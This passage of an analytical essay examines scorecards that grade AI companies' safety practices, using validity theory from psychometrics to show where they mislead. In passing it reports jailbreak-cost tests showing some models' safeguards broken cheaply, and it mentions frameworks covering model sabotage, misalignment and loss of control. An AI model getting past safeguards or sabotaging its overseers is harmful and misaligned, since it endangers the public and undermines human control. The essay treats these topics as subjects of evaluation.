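# Why scorecards comparing AI companies' safety practices mislead, and how to make them fair

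## The scorecards and how they are made

An AI safety scorecard is a table that grades several AI companies on the same list of safety criteria. Each row is one criterion, such as whether the company has a bug bounty (a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws). Most scorecards cover the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and most give each company a single overall number or letter.

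A prominent example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it publishes the index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition came out in July with these overall grades, on the American scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0:

| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
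| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

A reader of this table would naturally conclude that Anthropic is a safer company than Mistral, and some will also suppose that its models are safer to use. The press and FLI both encourage the first conclusion. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal, presented the index as a "safety ranking", and FLI's own summary puts Mistral "dead last on safety". Whether the index supports that conclusion depends on what the raters looked at and how they turned it into letter grades.

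### The documents behind the grades

Raters mostly read what AI companies publish, especially safety frameworks and system cards, because outsiders see little of what happens inside the companies.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models, for instance help with building biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, or an AI system escaping its developers' control. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI. At the core of a typical framework is an if-then rule. The company names a level of dangerous capability that it will test for, and the safeguards it must have in place once a model reaches that level. Some companies also promised to pause if the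 safeguards were not ready, though FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped such pledges. Other common features, in the list that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sets out, are a timetable for testing, oversight from inside and outside the company, and a procedure for updating the policy. (METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced models.)

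Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, 2026) is one example of a safety framework. It has chapters on periodic risk reports, their outside review and governance, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary, but that description is less accurate than it was, because the law has begun to rely on these documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

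A system card, also called a model card, is the report a company publishes with a model, describing the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. It covers one model at one time, whereas a framework sets out what the company intends to do for future models. Cards vary a good deal in depth, even between models from the same company.

### What each scorecard rates

Three other scorecards rate different things from FLI's. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates safety frameworks, and the paper by Stelling and colleagues describes its method in full. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), a university project, rates how much companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition. AI Lab Watch (2025) was the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked what companies were doing to avert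 catastrophe.

| Scorecard | What the raters look at | Criteria | Top and bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Safety practices of nine companies | 37, in six domains | Anthropic C+, Mistral F |
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | Twelve safety frameworks | 65, weighted | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% |
| FMTI (Wan and colleagues), December 2025 | Disclosure by thirteen companies | 100, one point each | IBM 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 |
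| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Seven companies' actions against extreme risks | Seven weighted categories | Anthropic 27%, DeepSeek 1% |

FLI's list is the broadest. Its six domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. One of the risk-assessment criteria, "Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities", concerns whether a developer offers structured incentives for finding and disclosing safety problems specific to the behaviour of AI models. The list also has very different criteria, including results on outside safety benchmarks, dealings with the military, the quality of the whistleblowing policy, the company's position on an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and its willingness to fill in FLI's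 own survey.

SaferAI's researchers read only the companies' frameworks. Criterion 2.1.1.1, for example, is "Risk tolerance is at least qualitatively defined for all risks". To meet it, a framework must state the most risk the company will accept in each area, either as a quantity, such as economic damage from cyberattacks or deaths from biological weapons, or as a described scenario. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered every public document. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the scope because a framework is a formal commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company tried once, and because companies that publish a great deal would otherwise have an advantage. They took their criteria from established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation and call the standard aspirational, which partly explains why the highest score is 34%. A company that matched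 the best of its peers on every criterion would score 51%.

Because SaferAI scores published frameworks, its table leaves out Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, which have published none. FLI still grades these companies on safety frameworks, and gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- and DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

The FMTI is a different kind of scorecard because it measures openness, and only part of it concerns safety. Companies earn points for disclosing information to the public, and an alarming disclosure can earn a point just as a reassuring one can. The criterion "basic model information" covers the kinds of input and output a model handles, its size, its components and its architecture. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points on that or any other criterion in its group, according to the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model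 Transparency Index* (2025). The FMTI also has a bug-bounty criterion, one of only two on which Wan and colleagues found OpenAI's disclosure sufficient and Anthropic's insufficient.

Stein-Perlman based his scorecard on what he thought companies should do. One of his seven categories, "Prep for extreme security", covers whether a company is preparing to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and code against even the most capable state-level attackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Google DeepMind scored 5% in this category, Anthropic 3% and the other five companies zero.

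### From evidence to score

FLI's staff gather the evidence and outside experts grade it. For the Summer 2026 edition, the staff collected system cards, research papers, policies, leaders' interviews and testimony, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June 2026. They also e-mailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. The staff arranged this material in grading sheets, added notes on the relevant Chinese, European and American rules, and sent the sheets to seven reviewers, most of them academics.

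Each reviewer then gave each company a letter grade for each domain in his or her field. FLI set no weights for the criteria within a domain, so the reviewers decided for themselves what mattered most. The report names 37 criteria, but none receives its own grade. For example, a reviewer read about Meta's bug bounty along with the evidence on five other criteria and gave a single letter for risk assessment. FLI averaged the reviewers' letters to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall grade. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

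The averages hide wide differences. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety. The letters can also exaggerate small changes. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), gave OpenAI a C+ with a score of 2.31. A C+ begins at 2.3, so a fall of 0.03 was enough to lower the grade to a C.

SaferAI did its scoring in-house. One researcher scored three of the rating's four parts, a second scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Each criterion is scored 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A bare mention earns 10%, a partial treatment with few details earns 25%, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The researchers combined the criteria by weight within each part, then weighted the four parts equally. For each of the 780 pairings of company and criterion, they published the score, the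 passages it rests on and their reasoning, so readers can see exactly where they disagree. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, not the rewritten version 3.0. SaferAI has kept revising its ratings, most recently in July 2026, according to FLI.

For the FMTI, companies could supply much of the evidence themselves. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that Wan and colleagues approached 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these wrote their own transparency reports, and the FMTI team wrote the other six. For those six, the team also used an AI agent to look for disclosures that people had missed, and checked its findings by hand. The companies could then clarify their practices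 and disclose more. Each company is scored on one flagship model, and those in the current edition, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, have since aged. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the team had changed the criteria and made several of them harder, so the drop does not purely reflect changes in the companies.

AI Lab Watch based its scores on public information and one person's reading of it. It multiplied a company's score in each category by the category's weight. Anthropic scored 44% on risk assessment, which had a weight of 27%, so it earned about 12 of 27 possible points. Stein-Perlman himself wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. A reader replied by asking what a score of 50% would mean. FLI says the site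 was last updated on 15 September 2025, so its figures are no longer current.

The raters also borrow from one another. FLI used AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research, and it took its criteria for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also shared its evidence.

In early December 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) still listed the Summer 2026 edition as its current index. Most of the newer rankings published since July test models rather than company practices. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that breaking the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 took less than $300 each, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a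 safer future* (2026) combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a third project, which compares how models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, did worst in that comparison. All three titles refer to safety or security, so a newspaper reader could easily take the projects for rivals of the FLI index.

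### Who uses the results

The press is the most visible user of the scorecards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened commitments, then gave the grades and the changes in rank, with Meta rising from sixth to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh. A journalist needs to know whether such changes reflect what the companies did. Between the two editions, FLI added a reviewer and two criteria, on safety incidents and military use, and xAI failed to return the survey for the first time. Any of these might have changed a grade. Axios also reported that several of the reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI, which is useful to know because the grades rest on their judgement.

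Customers such as banks have a narrower question, which is how a model will behave in the product they are buying, with its safeguards in place. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) sensibly advised business readers to treat the FLI grades as a benchmark of how vendors govern themselves, not as certification of how safely individual models perform. A bank might use the grade to decide which suppliers to question closely, but the model tests would be closer to what it needs.

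Stelling and colleagues expect investors to use ratings to judge their exposure to AI-related risks, and campaigners to use them to argue for regulation. They suggest that regulators can check whether frameworks meet legal requirements and identify where the rules need strengthening. A ranking helps little with that, since the best of twelve frameworks may still fall short of the law. A detailed list of criteria, such as the FMTI's, is more useful. According to Wan and colleagues, the index's first edition influenced the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress.

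The companies read the scorecards too. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half of the companies now answer it, though hardly any showed interest at first. FLI's website lists ways for each company to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". A safety team with a limited budget would want to know which of those changes would also reduce risk. Mistral disputes the basis of its grade. It told Axios that the approach penalises open models such as its own, because the businesses that deploy them decide how to adapt them and can build in the safety controls they need.

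## What a safety score would have to measure

Anyone who uses a table of grades to conclude that one company is safer than another is inferring something nobody has observed. FLI's reviewers had to infer from documents how well each company controls the risks of its models. Psychologists who test for intelligence or anxiety face much the same problem. Since the 1950s they have argued about what justifies such inferences, in a field called validity theory, and much of what they worked out also applies to scorecards.

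### Constructs

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that testers assume people have and expect test performance to reflect. Not every test needs a construct. A school can check a multiple-choice spelling test against ordinary dictation, because dictation is what the school cares about. Anxiety has no agreed measure to check a test against, so the tester has to argue from indirect evidence.

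Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might instead pick out ambitious students, who would also sweat at the news. Ambition becomes an unlikely explanation if the scores also correlate with an established anxiety scale and with friends' ratings of how tense the student is, but hardly at all with career aims or social class.

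Safety raters need this kind of argument too, because the catastrophes that safety frameworks address have not happened, so nobody can check the grades against them. Expert opinion is no substitute for that check. In another of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. The rating is based on a small sample of behaviour, as a test score is, and needs just as much checking. The same is true of the grades given by FLI's seven reviewers. A company might get a high grade because it publishes a lot. To rule this out, a rater would have to find companies that publish little but manage risk well, or publish a lot but manage it badly, and show that the grades match how well they manage risk.

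*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas to computing. It stresses the difference between a construct, such as socioeconomic status, and the observable thing that stands in for it, such as income. Income is only a partial stand-in, because education and occupation matter too. It can also be measured wrongly even when the arithmetic is correct. Britain's Universal Credit benefit system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account in a rolling month. If a worker paid £1,000 a month received one payment on 30 March and the next on 29 April, the system could treat them as earning £2,000 a month and cut their next benefit payment.

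### Four meanings of "safer"

Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an "essentially contested" construct, because people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. Many disputes about how to calculate it are really disputes about those ideas. Much the same is true of safety. When people call one AI company safer than another, they may be talking about any of four constructs:

- transparency, or how much the company tells outsiders about its models and practices
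- the quality of its stated policy, or how well its published rules would work if it followed them
- the quality of its practice, or what it does to find and limit risks, published or not
- expected harm, which is the probability of each harm its models might cause in a given period, multiplied by the severity of that harm and added up.

Two companies can easily change places from one construct to the next. Take two imaginary ones, Alder and Birch.

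| Construct | Alder | Birch | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publishes all its test results | Publishes almost nothing about its models | Alder |
| Stated policy | Two vague pages | A long, precise safety framework | Birch |
| Practice | Tests for months; safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse | Ignores its framework; no tests, no safeguards | Alder |
| Expected harm | Very capable model | Weak model | Birch |

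The last row may look odd, since Alder is the careful company. Suppose that each year 1,000 people ask each company's model for help with a biological weapon. Alder's safeguards stop 990 of them, but the other ten get help that makes a real difference. Birch's model answers all 1,000 but gives them nothing they could not find in a textbook. For now, Alder's model does more expected harm. But if Birch releases a model as capable as Alder's and changes nothing else, all 1,000 people will get real help from Birch. A regulator worried about the next few years therefore has good reason to care about a company's safety practices, even where present harm is low.

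The existing scorecards measure different items on this list. The FMTI rates transparency, and SaferAI rates stated policy. AI Lab Watch tried to rate practice, as far as public information allowed. FAR.AI's figures for the cost of breaking a model's safeguards cover one part of expected harm, which also depends on what an attacker gains by breaking them. FLI's index combines all four, so a reader cannot tell from Anthropic's C+ which of them put it ahead.

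Tests of models have the same problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that safety is not a single concept, and found that only 38% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed explicitly tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should separate debates about what a concept means from debates about how to measure it, partly so that people with other kinds of expertise could join the first debate. That would suit scorecards, because a bank or a campaigner may have firm views on what "safer" should mean but none on how to weight 65 criteria.

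### When a reading of a score is valid

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a test's scores, not of the test itself. He applied this to institutions as well as people, with school dropout rates as one of his examples. Whether the FLI index is valid therefore depends on what people take its scores to mean and what they do as a result. Similarly, IBM's 95 out of 100 on the FMTI is good evidence that IBM discloses a great deal, but hardly any evidence that its models are harmless.

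*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on the use of language models as judges, sets out Jacobs and Wallach's list of the kinds of evidence that can bear on a reading. The list includes whether the measure covers every relevant aspect of the construct, whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and whether it predicts what it should.

Messick described two threats to validity that he thought were present in every assessment. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the assessment leaves out part of the property it is meant to measure. SaferAI's rating has this fault if readers take it as a measure of how well companies manage risk, because it leaves out everything a company does that its framework doesn't promise. The omission isn't a problem if readers take it as a rating of the frameworks.

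The second threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ for reasons unrelated to the property being measured. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge worded so difficultly that poor readers lose marks on things they know. FLI grades companies partly on whether they answer its survey, which may have a similar effect. xAI did not return the form, but that is weak evidence about how well it controls its models. Irrelevant features can also make a test too easy, as when a pupil already knows the reading passage.

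What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick admits that this is contentious. Skill in explaining mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of what American maths teachers call mathematical power. FLI could likewise defend its survey criterion as evidence that a company is willing to answer to outsiders. That defence is fair if the grade is about transparency but poor if it is about practice, and FLI's overall grade covers both.

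### Whether safety has to cause the score

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a simpler and stricter definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view validity does belong to the test, and a correlation is not enough to establish it, just as a bathroom scale does not measure height even though tall people tend to be heavy.

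Suppose rich AI companies employ more policy writers, who raise their scores, and more safety testers, who improve their practice. Scores would then correlate with good practice without depending on it. Someone who follows Messick could defend the score as a rough guide to practice as long as the correlation held, but for Borsboom and his colleagues, it would not measure practice at all. The disagreement starts to matter once companies care about their scores, because a company can then raise its score by hiring another writer without changing its testing. The correlation that the rater relied on breaks down, whereas hiring a writer would not have raised a score that depended on the testing itself.

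The causal view also raises the question of whether there is any single property to measure, which raters tend to skip. A company may protect its model weights well and its whistleblowers poorly, and it is not obvious that both depend on a general ability to manage risk. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines this question for HarmBench, a widely used test of AI models. HarmBench can measure a model's tendency to decline harmful requests only if there is one such tendency. The paper looks for it first in the pattern of the models' responses and then in evidence from outside the test. Nobody appears to have done the same for a scorecard of companies, and it would be hard with only nine or thirteen companies to study.

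*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats the causal and argument-based accounts as complementary. The first describes what has to be true in the world, and the second describes how to justify a conclusion about it. That seems the sensible way to treat scorecards. Raters cannot prove that good practice causes their grades, but they can look for cases where a company's practice changed and check whether its grade changed too.

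### Reflective and formative scores

How a rater should check a score depends on which way the influence runs between the property and the criteria. In a reflective measure, the property causes the answers. If a room warms up, every thermometer in it rises. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, gives the standard equation, which for a single criterion comes to

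*y* = *λη* + *ε*

where *y* is the score on that criterion, *η* is the hidden property, *λ* is how strongly the property affects the score, and *ε* is error.

In a formative measure, the answers make up the property. One version leaves room for ingredients that the list has missed. Another, the composite, is simply a weighted sum:

*c* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here each *x* is the score on one criterion and each *w* is that criterion's weight. SaferAI's percentages and the FMTI's points are composites in this sense. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses*, a paper on psychiatric diagnosis, describes formative models as "measurement by fiat" because someone has to decide which components count. Its example is professional accreditation.

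A bug bounty fits either model. It may be a symptom of good management, in which case a rater could replace it with another symptom and lose little information. Or paying outsiders to find flaws may be part of managing risk well, in which case a rater who drops the bounty from the scorecard is no longer measuring quite the same thing.

If companies that do well on one criterion also do well on most of the others, that is mildly encouraging for a reflective measure, since one cause should push all the answers the same way. For a formative measure, it is irrelevant. A building inspector's list might cover wiring, fire exits and sprinklers. The list would be no more trustworthy if buildings with good wiring also had good exits, and sprinklers would still belong on it if they did not go with the rest. Kruasom says that internal consistency is not a test of validity for formative indicators, and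 adds that answers can agree because of shared wording or a shared method. In a scorecard, they might agree because one company has a large policy team that writes about everything.

To defend a formative score, a rater needs to show that the items cover the property, that each one matters, and that the ranking does not depend on one doubtful item. Changing the items or their weights changes what the total means. Both the FMTI and FLI changed their criteria for the latest edition, so their new scores are not quite the same quantities as the old ones. Under the causal definition, a composite does not measure anything, because the rater constructs it from the items. It can still be useful, as accreditation is, if the items are the right ones.

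Many people who use a score never determine whether it is reflective or formative. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* (2026) examines an index that rates companies by counting words, and the data were not enough to determine which kind it is. But researchers who compare firms on the index assume it works the same way for all of them, a condition called measurement invariance, and the paper found that the index does not fully meet this condition. Safety scorecards also rate companies largely from text, so they need the same check.

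### From a higher score to a choice

Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational testing, turned the argument-based view into a procedure. His procedure is to write out the steps that lead from an observation to a decision, find the assumption behind each step, and look for evidence on the most doubtful assumptions. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his framework, names four steps: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for medical educators, pairs the steps with their assumptions. For a bank that reasons "company A scored higher than company B, so choose A", the steps are as follows.

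| Step | What the bank infers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The evidence about A earned a better grade than the evidence about B | The raters had comparable evidence on both and applied one standard |
| Generalisation | A would also come out ahead with other suitable criteria and reviewers | The criteria are a fair sample, and the result does not depend on who did the grading |
| Extrapolation | A's models will do less harm in the bank's product | Good documents go with good practice, and good practice with safer behaviour in this product |
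| Implications | The bank should choose A | The difference is large enough to matter and outweighs price, quality and other concerns |

The second step is partly possible for Anthropic's 2.66 and OpenAI's 2.28. If four reviewers grade a domain and one of them changes a company's mark by a full letter, the domain average moves by 0.25 and the overall score, an average of six domains, moves by about 0.04. That is far too little to close the 0.38 gap between the two companies, but it is more than the 0.03 by which OpenAI's score fell between editions. However, the bank cannot check how much the reviewers disagreed without their individual grades.

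The weak step is extrapolation, because the bank has to infer a company's conduct from its documents, a model's safety from that conduct, and then the safety of a product that the bank itself has configured. Test results shorten this chain of inference but do not remove the problem. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that their scores depend on the testing protocol. The benchmarks were valid measures of concrete kinds of harm, but failed substantially where the harm depends on norms or context. One harm a bank might worry about, unsuitable advice to a vulnerable customer, depends on context.

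The bank can't necessarily cover each step with a separate piece of evidence. Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two findings may both be sound and still not support a conclusion together, because they concern different systems, users, conditions, outcomes or periods. Legal-research companies, for example, advertised their tools as free of hallucinations based on how they had built them, but a later study measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The FLI grade concerns a company and the evidence about it up to June 2026, FAR.AI's test concerns one model under attack, and a pilot study at the bank would concern the actual product. Although all three are about "safety", the first two may add nothing to the pilot, which replaces them if it is good enough.

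The last step, deciding how to use the score, raises a different question. Messick counted the consequences of using a score as part of its validity. Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that supporting what a score means is separate from supporting a particular use of it, and that the word "validity" has confused the two. His separation is more practical for scorecards, since it lets the bank accept that A has better safety practices and still buy from B, perhaps because B's product is easier to monitor.

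When one step in the chain is weak, the scorecard can still support a narrower claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure has the user state the intended conclusion, list the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against them, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) offers policymakers a shorter version, which is to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Applied to the FLI table, either method leads to something like "reviewers who read the evidence up to June 2026 thought better of Anthropic's safety practices than of OpenAI's". A bank could use that conclusion to decide which suppliers to question first, but it would need evidence about the product itself to choose one.

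## Differences in scope that a shared criterion hides

A scorecard row works well when companies do the same thing in different amounts, such as testing a model for three days or three weeks. But companies often use the same name for practices that differ in scope, meaning the models, products, risks, users and period they cover. It is then unclear what doing "more" would mean.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) found bug bounties at five of the nine companies it assessed, but the bounties differ in scope. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past its safeguards against harmful biological questions. xAI pays up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws, such as leaks of user data, and explicitly excludes the behaviour of its models. Someone who got xAI's model to explain how to grow a pathogen would earn nothing, even if xAI raised its maximum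 reward to $35,000. FLI instructs reviewers in its definition to concentrate on model behaviour, so they could allow for the difference. But in its summary FLI credits Meta with bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", while in its grading sheet it describes a Meta programme that covers only privacy and security.

### Three criteria at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the top three companies in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) table, all set capability thresholds, use outside testers and have written about when they would hold back a model. A yes-or-no scorecard could mark each of them "yes" on all three practices. The details below come from FLI's grading sheets, which describe the companies' documents as of 3 June 2026.

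A capability threshold is the level of danger that triggers a rule in a safety framework. Anthropic's relevant documents are its Responsible Scaling Policy and a newer Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote with legal requirements in mind. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Capability thresholds | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
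| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Scaling policy: CBRN, sabotage by the model, automated research. Compliance framework: also cyberattacks and manipulation | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Compliance framework: harms such as 50 deaths or $1 billion. Scaling policy: threats on a global scale | "Severe" or "significant", without figures |
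| Trigger | High: the model adds to existing routes to severe harm. Critical: it opens new ones | For weapons, help with producing known types, then novel ones | Critical Capability Levels for severe harm, each with an earlier alert threshold; Tracked Capability Levels for lesser harm |
| Models and internal use | Models at or near Critical need safeguards during development, even if never released | Compliance framework: mainly released models, and some internal uses | Misuse rules: external release only. Research and misalignment rules: also high-risk internal use |
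| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of a safety group; a board committee can overrule them | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate" governance body, with no single one named |

The word "critical" could easily mislead a reader comparing companies in the table. OpenAI uses it for the higher of two levels, while Google DeepMind includes it in the name of every main threshold. The results are also hard to compare. On cyberattacks, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High but not Critical. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so its cyberattack tests of Claude Opus 4.7 led to no decision under that policy. Readers can't tell from these findings which model is most capable of cyberattacks, or which company would tighten its safeguards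 first.

The thresholds for harm differ too. An attack that killed 500 people would count under Anthropic's compliance framework but fall short of the thousands in OpenAI's definition. A rater who asked only whether each company defines harm in numbers would give both the point.

Some of these entries may soon be out of date. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was replacing the April 2025 framework that FLI had graded. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

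External testing before release varies just as much. The Future of Life Institute recorded these arrangements for each company's flagship model:

| External testing | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named testers | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | UK government institute | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
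| Risks | Biology, cyberattacks, deception and sabotage | Cyberattacks, misaligned behaviour | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation |
| Longest access | Two to three weeks | Not stated | Two to three weeks |
| Timing | Finished after broad internal use had begun | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who controls publication | OpenAI has the final say over its system card; testers need approval to publish pre-release results | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review | Google DeepMind publishes its own summary |

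OpenAI has the longest list of testers, which is partly why FLI's reviewers put it first for risk assessment. But its staff were already using the model widely when the outside tests ended, whereas Meta's outside tests of its Muse Spark model finished before broad internal use. This timing hardly matters for the risk that a member of the public will misuse the model, but for the risk that the model will sabotage the company's own research, Meta's earlier tests may be worth more than another two testers. A score based on the number of testers doesn't account for timing. The testers also worked under different conditions, which affects what their results mean.

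Conditions for pausing are the hardest of the three to compare, because the companies do not always mean stopping the same activity. OpenAI's framework includes halting development among the measures for a model at the Critical level. It also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to other developers' releases, provided that overall risk does not rise, OpenAI publicly admits the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developers'. Anthropic once promised to pause on its own if necessary, but now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. If its case for continuing rests largely on the risks that competitors already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve. Google DeepMind's main rule concerns release, which can go ahead only after a governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. One of FLI's reviewers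 thought the company had in effect voided its earlier commitments to pause.

A tick for "has conditions for pausing" would hide differences in what companies' policies require. If a model became dangerous while still in training, and a competitor had already released something similar, OpenAI would have to halt or justify weaker safeguards. Anthropic could continue with the approval of its board and trust. Google DeepMind might not make its main decision until someone wanted to use or release the model.

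OpenAI has since described something short of a pause. In August 2026, after a security incident involving one of its model evaluations and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* how new safeguards were guiding the speed of its work. In November, it set out different protections for each stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*: sealed-off environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and defences against misuse for public release. A rater would have to decide whether slowing down counts as pausing, and at which stage.

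### Measurement invariance

Differences in scope become unfair when they lower the scores of one kind of company for reasons unrelated to what the score is about. The formal condition for avoiding this is measurement invariance:

P(score | construct, group) = P(score | construct)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". If the construct is how carefully a company manages risk, then once you know how careful a company is, learning that it is Chinese or that it publishes its model weights should not help you predict its score. The condition allows groups to have different average scores. If American companies were more careful than European ones, for example, they would have a higher average score on a fair scorecard.

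Here is an invented case where the condition fails. Hazel and Rowan are two AI developers. Hazel hosts its model, so people can use it only through Hazel's servers, while Rowan lets anyone download the weights. They are equally careful, in the sense that each has an 80% chance of adopting any safeguard it is able to adopt. A rater gives one point for each of these practices:

- testing for dangerous abilities before release
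- bringing in outside testers before release
- removing dangerous material from the training data
- watching for users who misuse the model
- being able to withdraw a faulty model within a day.

Rowan cannot do the last two, because its model is open-weight and runs on other people's computers. Although both companies are 80% careful, Hazel, which hosts its model, can expect 5 × 0.8 = 4 points (80%), while Rowan can expect 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 points (48%). Hazel has a 33% chance of full marks (0.8⁵), and Rowan has none.

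The scorecard can even rank companies in the wrong order. A hosted developer with only a 50% chance of adopting each safeguard would score 2.5 points on average, just ahead of Rowan's 2.4. If the rater counted only the practices available to each company, Rowan would average 2.4 out of 3, or 80%, the same as Hazel.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral's complaint to Axios, that FLI's index penalises open models, is of this kind. The company's statement was short, but the argument seems to go like this:

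1. Businesses that use Mistral's models decide how to fine-tune and deploy them.
2. Those businesses can build in the safety controls that their own setting requires.
3. So a rating of the developer alone misses some of the work that makes an open model safe in use.
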